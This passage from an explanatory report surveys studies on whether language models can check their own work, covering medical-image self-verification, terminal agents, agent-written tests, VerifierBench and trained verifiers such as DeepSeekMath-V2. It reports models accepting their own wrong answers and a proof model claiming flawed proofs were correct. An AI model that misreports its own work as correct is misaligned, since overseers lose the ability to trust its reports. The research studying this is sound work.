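The gains were larger in logic and mathematics than in subjects that depend on knowing facts. They were highest on Sudoku, school mathematics (GSM8K), competition mathematics (AIME) and 3SAT, a puzzle of finding truth values that make a logical formula true. To check a proposed 3SAT solution, a verifier only has to go through the formula clause by clause. Checking an answer about chemistry, by contrast, takes much the same knowledge as answering the question. Even in logic and mathematics, models gained little from checking their own answers. Some models may also have been trained on the AIME problems.

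The 3SAT result doesn't apply directly to inference rules. Every formula in the test had a solution, so the correct answer was always something a model could check by substituting it into the formula. A proposed counterexample to an argument can be checked in the same way, but a claim that the argument is valid can't. These results suggest that models may be useful for checking proposed counterexamples, but they are much weaker evidence about whether a model can tell that its own rule is sound.

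### Six models checking medical images

In *Verification Mirage*, Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) studied a task where checking is about as hard as answering. Six open-weight models answered questions about medical images from five datasets. Then, in a new conversation, each model saw the image, the question and its own answer and judged whether the answer was correct. On average, the models accepted 71.0% of their wrong answers.

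A verifier that is lenient toward all answers would produce the same figure, so the researchers also had every model judge wrong answers from all six, without saying which model had written them. They adjusted statistically for lenient verifiers and for errors that would fool anyone. The odds of a model accepting a wrong answer were still between 2.32 and 8.53 times as high when the answer was its own. A model that accepts half of other models' errors would therefore accept about 70% of its own at the low end of that range and about 90% at the high end.

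Models that answered wrongly and tried again without seeing their first attempt still made the same or a compatible error 79.0% of the time. Some repetition is unavoidable if a question has only a few possible answers, since the second wrong answer to a yes-or-no question has to match the first. Another experiment replaced the image with a similar one from the same dataset. The models still accepted 66% of the wrong answers and 70% of the right answers they had accepted before, so many of their verdicts depended little on the image's details.

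Jin and colleagues designed a repair called MirageCheck, which re-examines only the answers a model has accepted, such as a statement that a shadow is in the left lung.

1. **Contrast.** The model answers the question again without seeing its earlier answer. If it now says the right lung, it turns the disagreement into a neutral question, such as which side the shadow is on.
2. **Measure.** In a new conversation, the model sees only the image and this neutral question, and records what it observes.
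3. **Bind.** The model receives that record and the two answers in random order, and decides which answer the record supports. The original acceptance stands only if the record supports the original answer.

MirageCheck reduced the average share of wrong answers that models accepted from about 73% with ordinary self-checking in this comparison to 39.5%. The reported averages imply that the share of right answers accepted also fell, from about 84% to 62%. The models were right about 41% of the time before any checking, so an accepted answer would be right roughly 45% of the time with ordinary self-checking and 52% with MirageCheck. This is an improvement, but accepted answers would still be too unreliable for a doctor to depend on.

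The researchers also had the models revise their answers over five rounds, using their own verdicts as feedback. With ordinary self-checking, average accuracy fell from 41.2% to 38.6%. Depending on the dataset, between 67% and 96% of the answers that started out wrong were still wrong at the end, and the model judged them correct. MirageCheck prevented this drop in accuracy but didn't improve the answers, with accuracy staying at 41.3%.

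These models are small, with roughly 4 to 8 billion weights, and many of their mistakes come from misreading images, not from faulty inference rules. In a comparison of five models, they accepted a share of wrong answers that was 22 to 34 percentage points higher on medical images than on general ones. The exact figures are therefore weak evidence of how well a leading model would check a logical argument, although models also tended to accept their own errors in the New York study of text.

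### Agents that can run their work

Many recent systems can check their work by running it. One example is the terminal agent, a language model that carries out tasks by typing commands into a computer. In *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?*, Luo, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested ten of these agents on 89 tasks. They identified the moment when an agent first had a complete solution, recreated the computer's state at that moment, and ran the official test on it, so that they could compare the agent's own verdict with the test result.

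The agents almost always checked their first complete solution. They accepted 90% of the correct ones and found an error in 61% of the wrong ones. When they reported an error, they were right 93% of the time, but only 52% of the solutions they accepted were correct.

Together, the averages imply that only about 31% of the first solutions were correct, so passing the check raised the chance that a solution was right by roughly 20 points, to 52%. The agents repaired 49% of the errors they detected. By the end of the task, their accuracy was on average 25.4 points higher than it had been for their first complete solutions, and every agent had improved.

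This is much better than the record of the models in the New York study, probably because a terminal agent gets outside evidence. If a program crashes or prints the wrong total, the agent doesn't have to rely on its own assessment of the code. The comparison isn't quite fair, though, because an agent may write its first version quickly when it can test it afterward.

Running a program helps an agent catch a mistake only if the test can reveal it. An agent that reads a conditional backwards may put the same misreading into both its program and its test. Similarly, a model may repeat a mistake when it translates its reasoning for a solver.

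In *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models*, Hamdi, Shor and Lejeune (2026) analysed 249 runs in which recent models, working as agents, submitted incorrect code for engineering calculations. In 28.5% of the runs, the agent's tests contained the same error as its code. Poor test coverage was more common (73.1%), as was reliance on general consistency checks that many wrong programs would also pass (70.3%). A run could have several of these faults. Because the researchers looked only at failures, the figures don't show how often agents' tests are bad overall.

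In the study by Hamdi and colleagues, when Claude Opus 5 could run and revise its code, it had a 96.5% chance of getting at least one of three attempts right, but only a 77.1% chance of getting all three right. Using separate agents for coding and testing gave the best results, raising these figures to 97.6% and 88.8%. This fits the idea that a checker should make different mistakes from the solver, but Hamdi and colleagues call the configuration exploratory, and there were only 17 tasks.

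Models that wrote good code also didn't necessarily write good tests. In a separate comparison without running any code, the model that wrote the most correct programs succeeded 87.1% of the time, but only 49.9% of its tests accepted a correct program and rejected the researchers' faulty ones. Another model's tests did both 82.6% of the time.

When models write programs to judge an agent's work, the programs tend to reject too many valid solutions. *VerifierBench* (2026) tested 19 models on a collection of such tasks. All of them, including GPT-6 Astra, which had the highest overall score, were better at rejecting bad solutions than at accepting valid ones. The share of valid solutions accepted ranged from 21% to 70% across the models. On one group of tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol's programs rejected every attempt to fool them but accepted only 23% of the valid solutions. As with Amazon's service, an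 examiner may prefer this kind of error, but it leaves people with a lot of good work to review by hand.

### Training a model to check itself

Most of these models had no special training in judging their own answers, but Chen and colleagues trained three small Qwen2.5 models to do this. Each model answered mathematics problems, and a simple program labelled each answer by comparing it with a reference answer. The model then judged its own answers, and the training rewarded it when its verdict matched the label. The researchers trained other copies of the same models only to solve the problems.

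The table shows how accurately the models then judged solutions written by a different model.

| Model size (billions of weights) | Before training | Trained to solve | Trained to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 45.6% | 46.0% | 62.3% |
| 3 | 59.8% | 55.2% | 65.7% |
| 7 | 64.5% | 68.8% | 69.5% |

Training the smallest model to solve problems hardly improved its ability to check solutions, and the same training made the middle model worse at checking. Chen and colleagues conclude that learning to solve problems doesn't bring a matching improvement in checking. The largest model fits this conclusion less well, because it judged solutions almost equally well after either kind of training. The researchers didn't test larger models or subjects other than mathematics.

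Learning to check also made the models better at solving. Those trained only to check solved about as many problems as those trained only to solve, and the largest did so with about a quarter as much text. When Chen and colleagues alternated the two kinds of training, all three models solved more problems on average than when trained only to solve. The largest solved 40.3%, compared with 38.9%.

This method's weakness for auditing inference rules is its labels. The reference contains only the final answer, so a solution that reaches the right number by an invalid step counts as correct. The model learns to predict whether an answer will match the reference, which isn't the same as learning to recognise a bad rule.

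In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) used labels that also cover the reasoning. Mathematicians scored proofs that a model had written in ordinary language, giving 1 for a complete proof, 0.5 for one with minor errors and 0 for one with a fatal flaw. The researchers then trained a verifier to list a proof's faults and predict its score. Because a verifier could predict the right score while inventing the faults, mathematicians also graded its lists, and the researchers used those grades to train a "meta-verifier" that checks whether the reported faults are real.

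At first, the model that wrote the proofs tended to claim they were correct even when the verifier could easily find flaws. To change this, the researchers had it assess each proof it wrote and rewarded it roughly as follows:

$$\text{reward} = 0.76 \times \text{proof score} + 0.24 \times \text{quality of self-assessment}$$

A model that writes a worthless proof and rates it perfect scores 0. If it accurately describes what is wrong with the proof, it can score 0.24. A perfect proof with an accurate assessment scores the full 1. The model therefore scores highest by finding and fixing its mistakes before it finishes, and if it can't fix them, it still scores higher by reporting them.

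In the last two rounds of training, the verifier and meta-verifier produced all the new labels. Shao and colleagues report that these labels agreed well with experts' judgements. The process still began with human knowledge, and any mistake the two programs shared could have entered the labels without either detecting it.

The results are the best evidence here that a model can learn to judge its own reasoning. Given a great deal of computing time, the finished model fully solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition for undergraduates, where the best human score was 90. Mathematicians graded these proofs. Every proof that fully solved a problem had passed 64 separate checks by the model, and the model usually identified the real faults in the others.

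The contests contained only 24 problems, however, and the model fully solved 20. Even if no flawed proof passed all 64 checks, that would only show that fewer than about 14% of passing proofs are flawed. The 64 checks also weren't independent, so a flaw the model can't detect could pass all of them as easily as one.

DeepSeek's search increases this risk because it repeatedly keeps the proofs that the model rates highest, which favours any whose faults the model fails to detect. *Verifier-Guided Self-Consistency* (Fadeeva, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes the same danger in other searches guided by trained verifiers. The candidates can converge on errors that the verifier scores highly, and a wider search may make the answers worse. The model's own scores wouldn't reveal that this had happened, but the mathematicians who graded the final proofs could have discovered it.
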